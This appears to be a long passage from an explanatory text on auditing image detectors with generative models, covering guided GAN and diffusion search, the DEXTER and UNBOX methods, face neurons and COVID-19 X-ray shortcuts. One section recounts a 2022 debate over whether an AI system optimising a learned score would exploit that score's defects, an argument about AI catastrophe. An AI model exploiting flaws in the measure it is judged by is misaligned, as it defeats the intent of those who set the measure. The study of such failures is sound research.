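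An audit before deployment should test whether the patterns a detector relies on remain predictive after a shift, using data from the place where the detector will work. Accuracy on the original benchmark is a poor substitute, because it can move in the opposite direction from accuracy on shifted data. When Carter and colleagues trained and tested ResNet18 with a fifth of the pixels randomly removed, its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.2% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted ones. Fragile patterns can do harm even without a shift. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which adversarially trained networks outperform standard ones. If someone may try to fool the detector, the auditor also has to search for the worst change that person could make, since average accuracy on new data will not reveal it.

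Whether people can recognise the pattern matters when a person has to check the detector's verdicts, or when a researcher claims that a neuron detects a named concept. To test this, researchers can show people the isolated pattern without its label, mixed with controls, and compare their accuracy with chance. The wording of the question affects the result. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give, and did well above chance on most of the adversarial images. This shows that they had some insight into the classifier, but not that they saw the labelled object in the images.

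An auditor checking whether a detector uses recognisable content should also avoid methods that favour readable explanations. Ilyas and colleagues warn that such methods can hide the patterns a network relies on, and the detector would then appear to pass.

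## How a generative model and a detector are combined

Searches that change pixels directly usually find images that don't look like photographs. To get realistic images, an investigator can search over the inputs of a generative model instead. These images are easier to interpret at a glance, but they depend on both the generator and the detector. A clear picture of a face may reflect what the generator usually produces more than what the detector responds to.

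### The search loop

A GAN's generator $G$ turns a code $z$, which is a list of numbers, into an image. Let $D(x)$ be the score of the detector under test. (Papers on GANs often use $D$ for the discriminator, which plays no part in this search.) The loop has four steps:

1. Draw a random code $z$.
2. Generate the image $G(z)$.
3. Run the detector on the image to get the score $D(G(z))$.
4. Change $z$ to raise the score, then return to step 2.

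An investigator with access to the detector's weights can use the gradient in step 4. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_z D(G(z)) = J^\top\,\nabla_x D(x), \qquad x = G(z),$$

where $J$ lists how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes. The factor $\nabla_x D(x)$ is the gradient that a search over pixels would follow. Multiplying it by $J^\top$ keeps only the part that a change of code can produce. If a faint checkerboard would raise the score but no change of code adds a checkerboard to the image, the search will not find it.

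Very unusual codes tend to produce distorted images, so most searches subtract a penalty:

$$\max_z\; D(G(z)) - \lambda R(z).$$

Here $R(z)$ measures how unusual the code is, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

In a simpler version, the investigator skips the updates, generates many images at random, and keeps those that make the detector fire. This amounts to a pure-noise test with the generator as the source of noise, and like that test, it is slow when the detector rarely fires.

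### Optimising or evolving the code

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, used gradient ascent on the code to picture what neurons and class outputs respond to. Their objective was

$$\max_z\; D(G(z)) - \lambda \lVert z \rVert.$$

The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations of one layer of an ImageNet classifier, with a discriminator to make the reconstructions look real. The code was therefore a list of 4,096 activations. That layer keeps details that help to distinguish ImageNet classes and loses others, so the generator's prior already includes some of what the classifier learned. Well-formed objects in the pictures may come partly from this prior, which makes them weaker evidence of what the detector responds to.

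Gradients are not available for a detector behind a web service or for a neuron in a living brain. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) uses a genetic algorithm instead. It keeps a population of codes, generates an image from each one and records the response to each image. The codes whose images produced the strongest responses become parents of the next generation. Each new code combines numbers from two parents, with small random changes. The algorithm still tries to maximise $D(G(z))$.

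Evolutionary search usually takes more queries than gradient ascent. With real neurons, the response to the same image also varies from one showing to the next, so an image can rank first in its generation partly by chance. Showing the final images again gives a fairer estimate of how strongly the neuron responds to them.

### Guided diffusion

A diffusion model builds an image over many small steps, and a detector can influence each of them. Let $y$ stand for "the content is present", and let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the detector assigns to this for image $x$. Bayes' rule gives

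$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y).$$

The last term does not depend on the image, so it disappears from the gradient:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x).$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term, because its estimate of the noise shows which change would make the image more typical of its training data. The detector supplies the second term, which *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) multiplies by a guidance scale $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0$ the detector has no influence. At $\gamma = 1$ the formula is Bayes' rule, and higher values exaggerate whatever raises the detector's score.

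The image is noisy for most of the generation process, and an ordinary detector is not trained on such images. Dhariwal and Nichol addressed this by training a classifier on noisy images. An auditor cannot do this, because retraining would change the detector being audited. A common workaround is to have the diffusion model estimate the finished image, run the original detector on that estimate, and pass the gradient back through the diffusion model. This is usually an approximation, so the samples may not follow the intended distribution exactly.

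It also matters whether the guidance uses a probability or a raw score. If the detector computes a score $s$ and converts it to a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, then

$$\nabla_x \log p = (1-p)\,\nabla_x s .$$

The detector's push is half the gradient of the raw score at $p = 0.5$ and a hundredth of it at $p = 0.99$. Guidance by a probability therefore weakens as the detector becomes confident, while guidance by a raw score keeps pushing towards more extreme images.

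### Searching with words

Text-to-image models draw a picture from a written prompt, so the prompt can take the place of the code. The search then ends with words as well as pictures. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, built such a search for image classifiers using gradients:

1. Start with a sentence that has some words missing.
2. Have BERT, a language model that can fill in missing words, complete the sentence. A "soft prompt", a list of adjustable vectors placed before the sentence, influences its choices.
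3. Have Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, draw the completed sentence.
4. Run the classifier on the picture and pass the gradient back through the whole chain to the soft prompt, which is the only part that changes.

The search minimises $-\log n$ for a class with probability $n$, and $-n$ for a neuron inside the classifier with activation $n$. Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, so DEXTER uses Gumbel-softmax, a standard approximation. BERT's vocabulary only partly overlaps with that of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. A BERT word without a counterpart becomes a list of zeros, and the search learns to avoid it.

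The gradient that reached the soft prompt was too weak to improve it reliably, so Carnemolla and colleagues added a second task. For each missing word, the program stores the choice with the best average result so far and trains the soft prompt to make BERT predict it. The average covers all the times that word came up, so one lucky picture is not enough for a word to be chosen. On 30 ImageNet classes, this raised the mean activation score of multi-word prompts from 12 to 75 out of 100.

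Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, removed the need for gradients. Their method needs only the probability that a classifier gives the target class. It starts from the prompt "a picture of a random object" and draws it with FLUX.1-schnell, a fast text-to-image model. The program then compares the new probability $s_t$ with a running average of earlier ones, $\bar s_{t-1}$:

$$T_t = s_t - \bar s_{t-1}, \qquad I_t = \max(0,\ \tau - s_t).$$

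$T_t$ shows whether the last change helped, and $I_t$ shows how far the probability is below a target $\tau$. A lookup table turns the two numbers into a short written instruction, such as to keep making small adjustments or to try a very different subject. One language model uses the instruction to suggest edits, and a second applies them to produce a new prompt of at most 20 words. The loop runs for up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the classifier assigns ten pictures in a row to the target class. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so a full run takes around four hours, compared with about ten minutes per class for DEXTER.

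When a prompt scores well, UNBOX also draws a picture from each of its meaningful words alone and scores each picture. The five words with the highest scores become the final description of the class. In a test on ten classes, Carnemolla and colleagues switched off both UNBOX's memory of good prompts and the instructions about the size of each change, and the similarity between the five words and the true class name fell from 0.90 to 0.50.

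The single-word test removes words that were in a good prompt only because the language model associated them with the subject, but it doesn't correct for the image model's associations. If the word "husky" makes FLUX draw snow, a classifier that responds only to snow will give "husky" a high score. The threshold for a good prompt is also low, a probability of 1% in most of the experiments, so a listed word need not make the classifier choose the class.

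Both methods can find only what an image model can draw from a short prompt. They suit spurious cues that have names, such as snow or water, but are poor at finding noise-induced activation, because no short prompt reliably produces a particular faint pattern of pixels.

### Who supplied the content

A simple model shows how the prior affects the result. Suppose the generator's images follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and the detector has the linear score $w \cdot x$. Guidance with scale $\gamma$ multiplies the density of each image by $\exp(\gamma\, w \cdot x)$:

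$$p_\gamma(x) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\, x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x + \gamma\, w^\top x\right).$$

Completing the square gives

$$-\tfrac12\,(x - \gamma\Sigma w)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \gamma\Sigma w) + \tfrac12\,\gamma^2\, w^\top \Sigma w .$$

The last term does not depend on $x$, so the guided images are also Gaussian, with the same covariance $\Sigma$ and a new centre at $\gamma\Sigma w$. This centre points along $\Sigma w$ rather than along the detector's template $w$, as the average of accepted noise does when pixels are correlated.

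Searches over a code $z$ have the same bias. Let $G(z) = Az$, where $A$ is a fixed matrix and the numbers in $z$ are independent with variance 1, so that $\Sigma = AA^\top$. One gradient step changes the code by $\eta A^\top w$ and the image by $\eta AA^\top w = \eta\Sigma w$. With a penalty of $\tfrac12\lambda\lVert z\rVert^2$, the search ends at $\Sigma w/\lambda$, the centre of the guided images for $\gamma = 1/\lambda$. An evolutionary search also moves the image along $\Sigma w$ on average if its mutations are independent and have the same typical size for every number in the code.

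Now take images with only two directions of variation. The first could be the broad shape of a face, which differs a lot between the generator's images, and the second a faint texture that hardly varies:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = (1, 3), \qquad \gamma = 1 .$$

The guided images are centred at $\Sigma w = (4, 0.03)$, so they show a large change of shape and almost no texture, even though one unit of texture raises the score by 3 and one unit of shape raises it by only 1. A strong prior can therefore hide a detector's sensitivity to noise. If the detector later runs on a camera whose sensor adds this texture with a standard deviation of one unit, its scores will swing by about 3 in either direction because of texture that barely appears in the guided images.

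The texture shift of 0.03 is hard to see in individual images, where the texture has a standard deviation of 0.1. It becomes clear when we compare the average of 400 guided images with the average of 400 unguided ones, because the standard error of the difference is only 0.007. Dividing each shift by the variance in that direction gives the template, $(4/4,\ 0.03/0.01) = (1, 3)$. This correction is much harder for real images, which have thousands of dimensions and are not Gaussian. The generator may also have no variance at all in some directions.

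The prior can also add content that the detector ignores. Suppose a face generator has learned from photographs in which glasses and grey hair often occur together, each with a variance of 1 and with a covariance of 0.8 between them. A detector that responds only to glasses has $w = (1, 0)$, but the guided images centre on $(1, 0.8)$. A viewer could easily conclude that the detector also responds to grey hair.

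### Checking what the generator contributed

Several changes to the experiment help separate the two contributions. The table shows each change applied to the shape and texture example, where the original centre was $(4, 0.03)$.

| Check | Result in the example | What it helps to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the guidance scale $\gamma$ | Centre at $(4\gamma,\ 0.03\gamma)$ | Content that is there before the detector has any influence |
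| Change the generator, so that texture has variance 1 | Centre at $(4, 3)$ | Content that depends on one generator's prior |
| Substitute a random detector | Centre almost always close to the shape axis | Features of the pictures that need no trained detector |
| Withhold the texture from the generator's training, so that its variance is 0 | Centre at $(4, 0)$ | Content that the detector cannot supply alone |
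| Search without a prior | Direction $(1, 3)$ | Sensitivity that the generator cannot show |

Varying $\gamma$ is the easiest check. If images at $\gamma = 0$ already have smooth skin and studio lighting, the detector is not the source of either. But in the example, raising $\gamma$ moves both coordinates in the same proportion, so the texture is no easier to notice.

Changing the generator does expose the texture if the new one has a different prior. Two generators trained on similar photographs will share many biases, so their agreement is weak evidence that the detector supplied the content. Agreement between two halves of the cryo-EM data was weak evidence of a real molecule for the same reason.

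A random detector is a useful control because its guided images also look realistic. In the example, if a random detector's template is equally likely to point in any direction, the texture in the centre is less than a tenth of the shape in about 98% of cases. Realism and a concentration on shape are therefore not evidence of what a trained detector has learned. The investigator has to look for differences between its images and those of many random detectors.

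The most direct way to test whether a detector can supply information about a class is to leave that class out of the generator's training data. If a generator trained without zebras produces recognisable ones when combined with the detector, much of the information about zebras must have come from the detector. If no zebras appear, the result is harder to interpret, because the detector may lack that information or the generator may be unable to produce images that score highly on the detector.

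The guided image should be compared with an image from an unconstrained search that has the same overall strength. The guided centre has a length of 4 and scores 4.1. The best image of that length is about $(1.3, 3.8)$, and it scores 12.6. A gap this large means that the detector responds strongly to a pattern that the generator rarely draws. Determining whether the pattern is noise or unfamiliar content takes a further test, such as training a new detector on it.

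Investigators who use written prompts can also compare them with the class name alone, as Carnemolla and colleagues did with DEXTER's prompts. They split their 30 classes into 15 for which the classifier relied on the object itself and 15 for which it relied on spurious cues. The table gives mean activation scores out of 100.

| Prompt | Classes with core features | Classes with spurious cues |
|---|---|---|
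| Class name only | 86.4 | 43.1 |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 78.5 | 41.2 |
| DEXTER's prompt | 87.9 | 63.0 |

For the first group, naming the class works almost as well as the whole search, so a high score for DEXTER's pictures is evidence of little more than Stable Diffusion's ability to draw the object. The 20-point gain for the second group is better evidence that the search found something specific to the classifier. But the scores vary widely between classes, with standard deviations of about 30 to 40 points in the second group.

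Carnemolla and colleagues also tested whether misleading starting words would distort the result, such as "lion" when the target class was a tiger. The search still recovered features of the target class. This shows that DEXTER can recover from a bad starting point, but every run used Stable Diffusion and so shared its biases. A stronger test would repeat the search with an image model that has different biases.

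Another test added the most prominent cue from each of DEXTER's written reports to the image prompt. The classifier's activation rose, which suggests that the language model did not invent the cues. Adding a cue may also have changed other parts of the image, so the test does not prove that the cue itself caused the rise.

### The argument about the most face-like image

A dispute in 2022 depended on the difference between the images a generator produces and the image that maximizes a detector's output. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questioned a step in the argument that superhuman AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. This step is the claim that human values are fragile, so that an AI with a slightly wrong version of them would bring about a terrible world. Grace compared values with faces, which are also complicated. The GAN-made faces on the website This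 Person Does Not Exist look human, with noses and all the other features in place.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, replied on Twitter that the supposedly most face-like image does not look human. The commenter cfoster0 objected that nobody makes faces by maximising a detector's output. cfoster0 argued that the most face-like image would be the one whose code has the highest probability density, which is the code with every number set to zero. For StyleGAN2-ADA, a face-generating GAN, that image is an ordinary face.

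These replies concern different things. The table separates them, using the example with shape and texture.

| Image | How to get it | Position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical sample from the generator | Draw $x$ from $p(x)$ | Centred on $(0, 0)$ | 0 on average |
| Guided sample, $\gamma = 1$ | Draw $x$ in proportion to $p(x)\,e^{D(x)}$ | Centred on $(4, 0.03)$ | 4.1 on average |
| Detector's maximum | Maximise $D(x)$ among images of length 4 | $(1.3, 3.8)$ | 12.6 |

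Grace's faces are typical samples, and Soares was referring to the detector's maximum. The face from the all-zero code is neither. That code is at the centre of the distribution and has a length of 0, while almost every random code of 512 independent numbers with variance 1 has a length close to 22.6.

Some participants took the relevant detector to be the GAN's discriminator, but a discriminator does not measure how face-like an image is. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives image $x$ the score

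$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ are the densities of real and generated images. If the generator matches the data perfectly, the score is ½ for every image that either source produces. For images that neither produces, the formula is zero divided by zero, and training puts no limit on the score. A strange maximum would therefore be unsurprising, and it would not mean that the generator had left out part of the face.

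Soares's defenders replied that the maximum is what matters if an AI system uses a learned score to choose its actions. One compared this to wanting an excellent essay, which requires a reliable measure of quality and not just the ability to produce typical essays. A measure can be accurate on typical essays and still fail on the unusual ones that a powerful search would find. Ege Erdil, who discussed Grace's essay with Ronny Fernandez in a recorded conversation, argued similarly that if engineers stop training the discriminator but keep training the generator, the generator eventually exploits some defect in the discriminator.

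An advocate of planning with diffusion models answered that nobody would freeze the discriminator on purpose. In guided diffusion, a better generator makes images more realistic, a better detector makes them match the request more closely, and engineers can improve both together. The advocate conceded that putting too much weight on the detector produces bizarre images, but saw this as a badly chosen setting. Erdil replied that people avoid the setting because they know it would fail, which was the point of the example.

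In the simple model, both descriptions are right for different values of $\gamma$. Suppose each coordinate can range only from $-5$ to $5$, as pixels have a limited range of brightness. At $\gamma = 1$, the most probable guided image is $(4, 0.03)$, which the generator might plausibly have produced without guidance. As $\gamma$ grows, shape reaches its limit at $\gamma = 1.25$ and texture at about $\gamma = 167$. Beyond that, the most probable guided image is $(5, 5)$, the detector's maximum, and the prior no longer affects it.

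For ordinary classifiers, fooling images support Soares's description of the maximum, but what the maximum looks like depends on how the detector was trained. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) maximised the class scores of a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes and got recognisable objects. They used no separate generator, though they started from random images that matched the average colours and layout of the class. Much of an image's content can therefore come from the detector.

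Erdil and Fernandez agreed that the comparison is also limited because people can judge almost perfectly whether a picture shows a human face, but not nearly as well whether a plan would have good results. A detector trained on their judgments of plans would learn what looks good to them. Erdil added that a face generator which fails once in a million images does no harm, while a single failure could be disastrous if an AI system were making important decisions. Both points hold regardless of what the most face-like image looks like. Another commenter defended Grace's original claim as the narrower one that learned models of complicated things do not leave out important parts. That claim does not require a detector that withstands every search.

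One defender of Soares made the testable prediction that if a diffusion model were trained on images of everything except faces, guiding it with a face classifier would rarely or never produce good faces, and the attempts would look weird and nightmarish. The commenter reasoned that guidance gives up some of the classifier's score to stay close to typical images, which works for faces only because faces are already typical.

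The simple model supports the same conclusion. Its texture, which has a tiny variance, can represent content that was almost absent from the generator's training. Bringing the texture to a value of 3 takes $\gamma = 100$, far more than it takes for shape to reach its limit. The picture would then contain the unfamiliar content, but everything familiar would be extremely distorted. Real generators are not Gaussian, however, and one that can draw eyes, skin and round objects might combine them into a face even if its training included almost no faces.

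None of the participants ran the experiment, but Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had earlier done something close to it. Their generator was trained on ImageNet, but it also produced recognisable pictures for a network trained to classify scenes such as kitchens and mountains. However, many ImageNet photographs have scenery in the background, so the generator had been trained on some examples of scenes. The same problem would arise with faces. ImageNet has no class for human faces, but Yang, Yau and colleagues found in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2022) that about 17% of its images show at least one.

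A proper test would remove every photograph with a face from the training collection, and probably the dolls, statues and masks too. Researchers would train a second model on an equally large collection that still included those images. They would guide both models with the same face detector at many values of $\gamma$, and have people judge the results alongside pictures guided by a random detector. They would also repeat the test with a detector trained to resist adversarial changes. If the face-free model produced good faces with that detector but not with the ordinary one, the ordinary detector would be the cause of the failure. If it produced good faces with neither, the generator might be unable to draw a face.

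## What audits with generative models have found

Researchers have used generative models to study neurons in monkeys' brains, classifiers of everyday photographs and classifiers of medical images. The generated pictures have suggested many cues that these detectors might use. The best evidence that a detector relies on a particular cue has usually come from a second experiment, in which researchers changed that cue and little else.

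### Face neurons that fire without faces

Neuroscientists call neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys face neurons if they fire more for faces than for other objects. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tested whether this name is accurate. They used XDream, the genetic search over a generator's codes, to evolve images that made individual neurons fire strongly, then asked people what the images looked like.

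To decide which neurons to count as face neurons, they used a selectivity index:

$$\text{FSI} = \frac{r_f - r_{nf}}{r_f + r_{nf}}.$$

Here $r_f$ is the neuron's mean firing rate for faces and $r_{nf}$ is its mean rate for other objects, both measured relative to its background rate. Face neurons had an index above 0.5, which means, when both rates are positive, that $r_f$ was more than three times $r_{nf}$. The comparison neurons had an index below zero. The main analysis used 39 images evolved for face neurons and 47 for the comparison neurons.

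The evolved images activated face neurons as strongly as photographs of faces did. One neuron fired 26 spikes per second above background for human faces and 64 for its evolved images. But online participants rarely saw faces in the evolved images.

| Images | "Yes" to "Is there a face?" | Face-likeness, 1 to 5 | Scatter of clicks on the "mouth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 | 0.9 |
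| Stylised faces | 84% | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 | 2.6 |

The last column measures how much people disagreed when told to click on the mouth, and 0 would mean they all clicked in the same place. The stylised faces are the generator's closest reproductions of face photographs. People recognised most of them, so the generator's unrealistic style does not explain why the evolved images did not look like faces.

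The images evolved for face neurons looked slightly more like faces than those evolved for other neurons, but the size of the difference depended on the question. When participants described the face-neuron images in one word, 14% wrote "monkey" and only 4% wrote "face". When "face" was one of five labels to choose from, they picked it 44% of the time for these images and 27% of the time for the other evolved images. The word "face" is also ambiguous, since participants answering a yes-or-no question about faces said "yes" to photographs of dogs 39% of the time, twice the rate for the face-neuron images.

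Bardon and colleagues conclude that face neurons respond to visual features common in faces, rather than to faces as a category. The name still fits fairly well for ordinary photographs, where the neurons' firing rates had an average correlation of 0.44 with people's ratings of face-likeness, compared with −0.07 for other neurons. This relationship partly held among photographs of objects other than faces. It did not hold for the evolved images, which had low ratings but produced some of the highest firing rates.

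Bardon and colleagues use a strict standard, under which a true face neuron must respond only to faces. Artificial classifiers would fail the same test, since a determined search can usually find an image that fools them. The experiment is good evidence that "face" is the wrong description of what makes these neurons fire. It provides little evidence about how often they fire wrongly on the things a monkey normally sees. Bardon and colleagues accept that the neurons may well serve to detect faces, and say that testing this would require disturbing the neurons' activity.

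The judges were people but the neurons came from monkeys, and a monkey might see a face where a person sees none. Bardon and colleagues also note that a population of neurons could represent the category even if no single neuron does.

Other recordings give some idea of what the features are. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, researchers swapped the eyes, mouths, heads and bodies in photographs of monkeys. Neurons in two face areas responded mainly to the individual parts and hardly at all to particular combinations. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reports a similar result for objects that look like faces. Parts such as the dark holes in a leather belt largely explained the neurons' preference for these objects, whether or not the parts were arranged like a face.

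Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone found in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* that face neurons also fire where the surroundings imply a face, such as above a body, even when no face is visible. The name "face neuron" therefore covers responses to parts of a face and to things that merely accompany one. It is safest to treat such a name as a summary of responses to the photographs used in testing, and to check it against images chosen to disprove it.

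### Spurious cues in image classifiers

DEXTER and UNBOX, the two methods that search with written prompts, have mostly been useful for finding cues in an object's setting. The table lists examples that Carnemolla and colleagues found with UNBOX in two ImageNet classifiers.

| Class | Classifier | What raised the score |
|---|---|---|
| Snorkel | ResNet50 | Water, waves and sea animals |
| Baseball player | ResNet50 | Outdoor sports settings in general |
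| Daisy | ResNet50 | Background vegetation |
| Space bar | ViT-B/16 | Typing, whether or not the key is visible |
| Horizontal bar | ViT-B/16 | Straight edges of unrelated objects |
| Library | ViT-B/16 | Classrooms and notice boards |

They supported these readings with heat maps of the regions that most affected the classifier's output. But the heat maps came from the same generated images, so they do not show how much the cues matter in real photographs.

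Carnemolla and colleagues also used DEXTER to compare several classifiers. According to DEXTER's reports, the "jeep" class was biased in an ordinary ResNet50 but not in a version trained to resist adversarial changes. The "baseball player" class was reported as biased in all four networks tested, which Carnemolla and colleagues take as a sign of bias in the shared training data. That is plausible, but the four audits also used the same image model, which could also explain the agreement.

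Some cues are hard to put into words. UNBOX did poorly on "howler monkey", probably because many ImageNet photographs of these monkeys contain dense foliage, whose textures are hard to describe in a prompt. Changing the prompt had little effect on the score, so the search had no clear direction.

### How the descriptions were scored

Carnemolla and colleagues scored UNBOX by comparing the five words it produced for each of 30 ImageNet classes with the true class name, keywords from captions of training photographs, and validation photographs of the class. The table also includes DEXTER and two older methods, WWW and CLIPDissect, which attach words to individual neurons. Each pair of numbers gives the scores for ResNet50 and ViT-B/16.

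| Method | Needs access to | Class name | Caption keywords | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WWW | Weights and images | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| CLIPDissect | Weights and images | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.36 |
| UNBOX | Output probabilities | 0.64 / 0.49 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.43 |
| Random words | Nothing | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 |

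UNBOX does well for a method that has access only to output probabilities, and it has the best scores on ViT-B/16 except on photographs. The comparison isn't entirely even. WWW and CLIPDissect describe neurons, so Carnemolla and colleagues had to combine the words for several neurons to describe a class. On the other hand, both methods had already used the validation photographs that appear in the last test.

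A bigger problem is that the scores reward closeness to the class name, even when the classifier relies on something else. If a classifier recognises the space bar by the act of typing, "typing" describes the classifier correctly but matches the class name poorly. Carnemolla and colleagues note that a low score may reflect a biased classifier instead of a failure of the method. Conversely, a method that only guessed the class name would score well without revealing any bias. The scores therefore measure whether the search found the right subject, and a separate test has to establish whether it found the cues the classifier uses.

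### Using the words to repair a classifier

One such test uses the words to find the photographs on which a classifier fails. In Waterbirds, the collection in which most waterbirds appear against water, DEXTER's words were "seas, sea, lake, harbor" for waterbirds and "fence, woods, jungle, backyard" for landbirds, none of which describes a bird. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people are men, DEXTER's words for the "blond" class were "woman, person, head, girl".

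Carnemolla and colleagues used CLIP to compare these words with every training photograph. If a landbird photograph matched the waterbird words better than the landbird words, they put it in a group of probable exceptions. They then retrained the classifier with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which concentrates on the group with the highest error. UNBOX's words went through much the same process. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

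| Source of the groups | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| True group labels | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| Captions of misclassified photographs (B2T) | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| DEXTER | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| UNBOX | 88.6% | 90.0% |

The words work about as well as the true labels, which is good evidence that they identify the cue. DEXTER and UNBOX search for the words without using the training photographs, but the repair needs them. A list of words can also pass the test when some of them are irrelevant. "Person" and "head" don't explain why the classifier fails on blond men, yet a list that includes them is enough to sort the photographs. Both collections have a single strong cue that is easy to name, and for UNBOX the researchers started the search with a hint about the subject, such as "a picture of a bird".

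### When a report lists too many biases

DEXTER also has a language model write a report on each class, based on captions of 50 generated pictures. To test the reports, Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers to distinguish faces of people aged 20 to 29 from those of people aged 50 to 59. One was trained on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. The other was trained on equal numbers of men and women.

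The report on the first classifier's younger class mentioned an excess of men, but only as a slight tendency, after alleged biases in skin tone and facial features. The report on the older class mentioned an excess of women, along with youthful looks and light skin. Nobody had planted these other biases or tested whether the classifier had them. They could have come from the classifier, from Stable Diffusion or from the language model's tendency to write what it has learned a bias report should contain.

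Raters gave the reports an average of 4.0 out of 5. However, the researchers had told them whether and how the training data were biased before asking whether each report identified this. The ratings therefore measure whether a reader who knows the answer can find it in the report. An auditor who did not know it would have had to choose among several candidates.

The test that added each report's most prominent cue to the image prompt is more informative. Across 30 classes, the classifier's average accuracy on the pictures rose from 65% to 81%. Accuracy rose for 20 classes, stayed at 100% for seven and fell for three. The largest fall, 17 percentage points, was for "rifle", where the cue was people in dark clothing.

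A cue can raise the share just by making the image model draw the right object. Pictures of a "puck" never triggered the puck class, while pictures that included the report's cue triggered it 79% of the time. The classifier may rely on the cue, or Stable Diffusion may seldom draw a hockey puck unless the prompt mentions something related to hockey. Removing the cue from real photographs of pucks would help show which explanation is right.

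### How to make and read a counterfactual image

Starting from a real image avoids some of these difficulties. A counterfactual image is a realistic edit of a real image that changes the detector's classification, and comparing the two shows what changed. For example, a healthy patient's X-ray might be edited until a classifier labels it diseased.

With a diffusion model, the edit has to balance three aims. If $x_0$ is the original image and $k$ the class that the investigator wants the detector to choose, the goal is an image $x$ with a high value of

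$$\log p(x) + \gamma \log p(k \mid x) - \lambda\, d(x, x_0).$$

The first two terms are those of guided diffusion, and the third penalises distance from the original. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, applied this approach to photographs of the retina:

1. Add noise to the original, stopping halfway through the diffusion model's usual schedule so that the main structures survive.
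2. Remove the noise in small steps with the diffusion model.
3. At each step, push the image towards class $k$ and back towards the original.
4. Run the classifier on the result to check that its verdict has changed.

The changes in a counterfactual image are together enough to change the verdict, but not every change has to matter. Suppose a letter in the corner of an X-ray adds 5 to a classifier's pneumonia score and cloudy lungs add 1. An edit that introduces both raises the score by 6 and changes the verdict. A radiologist who notices the cloudier lungs might conclude that the classifier recognises pneumonia, although the letter accounts for five sixths of the increase.

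The detector may also use features that the edit left unchanged because others were easier to change.

The amount of change also depends on $\lambda$. For retinal photographs with signs of diabetic eye disease, 27% of the edits meant to make the eye look healthy did not change the classifier's decision at $\lambda = 0.7$, compared with 6% at $\lambda = 0.3$. At 0.2, the edits removed the damage more completely but also altered the blood vessels. An auditor who saw only those images could wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on vessel shape. Ilanchezian and colleagues chose 0.5 partly by inspecting the images.

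### COVID-19 detectors that read the margins

In 2020, several groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and examined what they had learned. Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, taken mostly from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. A network could use any systematic difference between the two sets to predict the disease.

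The networks did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain, and simpler networks lost as much. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differences in how the hospitals labelled patients were not the main cause.

To see what a network could be using, DeGrave and colleagues trained a CycleGAN, a pair of generators that translate between two collections of images. One generator, $G$, makes negative X-rays look positive, and the other, $F$, does the opposite. Training penalises the difference between an X-ray and the result of translating it there and back,

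$$\lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert_1,$$

which discourages changes that have nothing to do with the difference between the collections.

The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. They also changed the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, other annotations, and the brightness of the image borders.

These generators were trained without the classifier, so their edits show how the two collections differ, including in ways the classifier might ignore. To address this, DeGrave and colleagues ran the classifier on the edited X-rays, and it reliably assigned the images to the new class. They concluded that the generators had altered most of the features the classifier used. The test does not establish this, because changing one dominant cue could have had the same effect.

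They then changed suspected cues by hand. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and in another negative X-ray moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tend to appear in the positive images. As a control, they made 1,000 changes with random patches of the same size. The number of random patches that had a larger effect can be calculated from the reported p-values.

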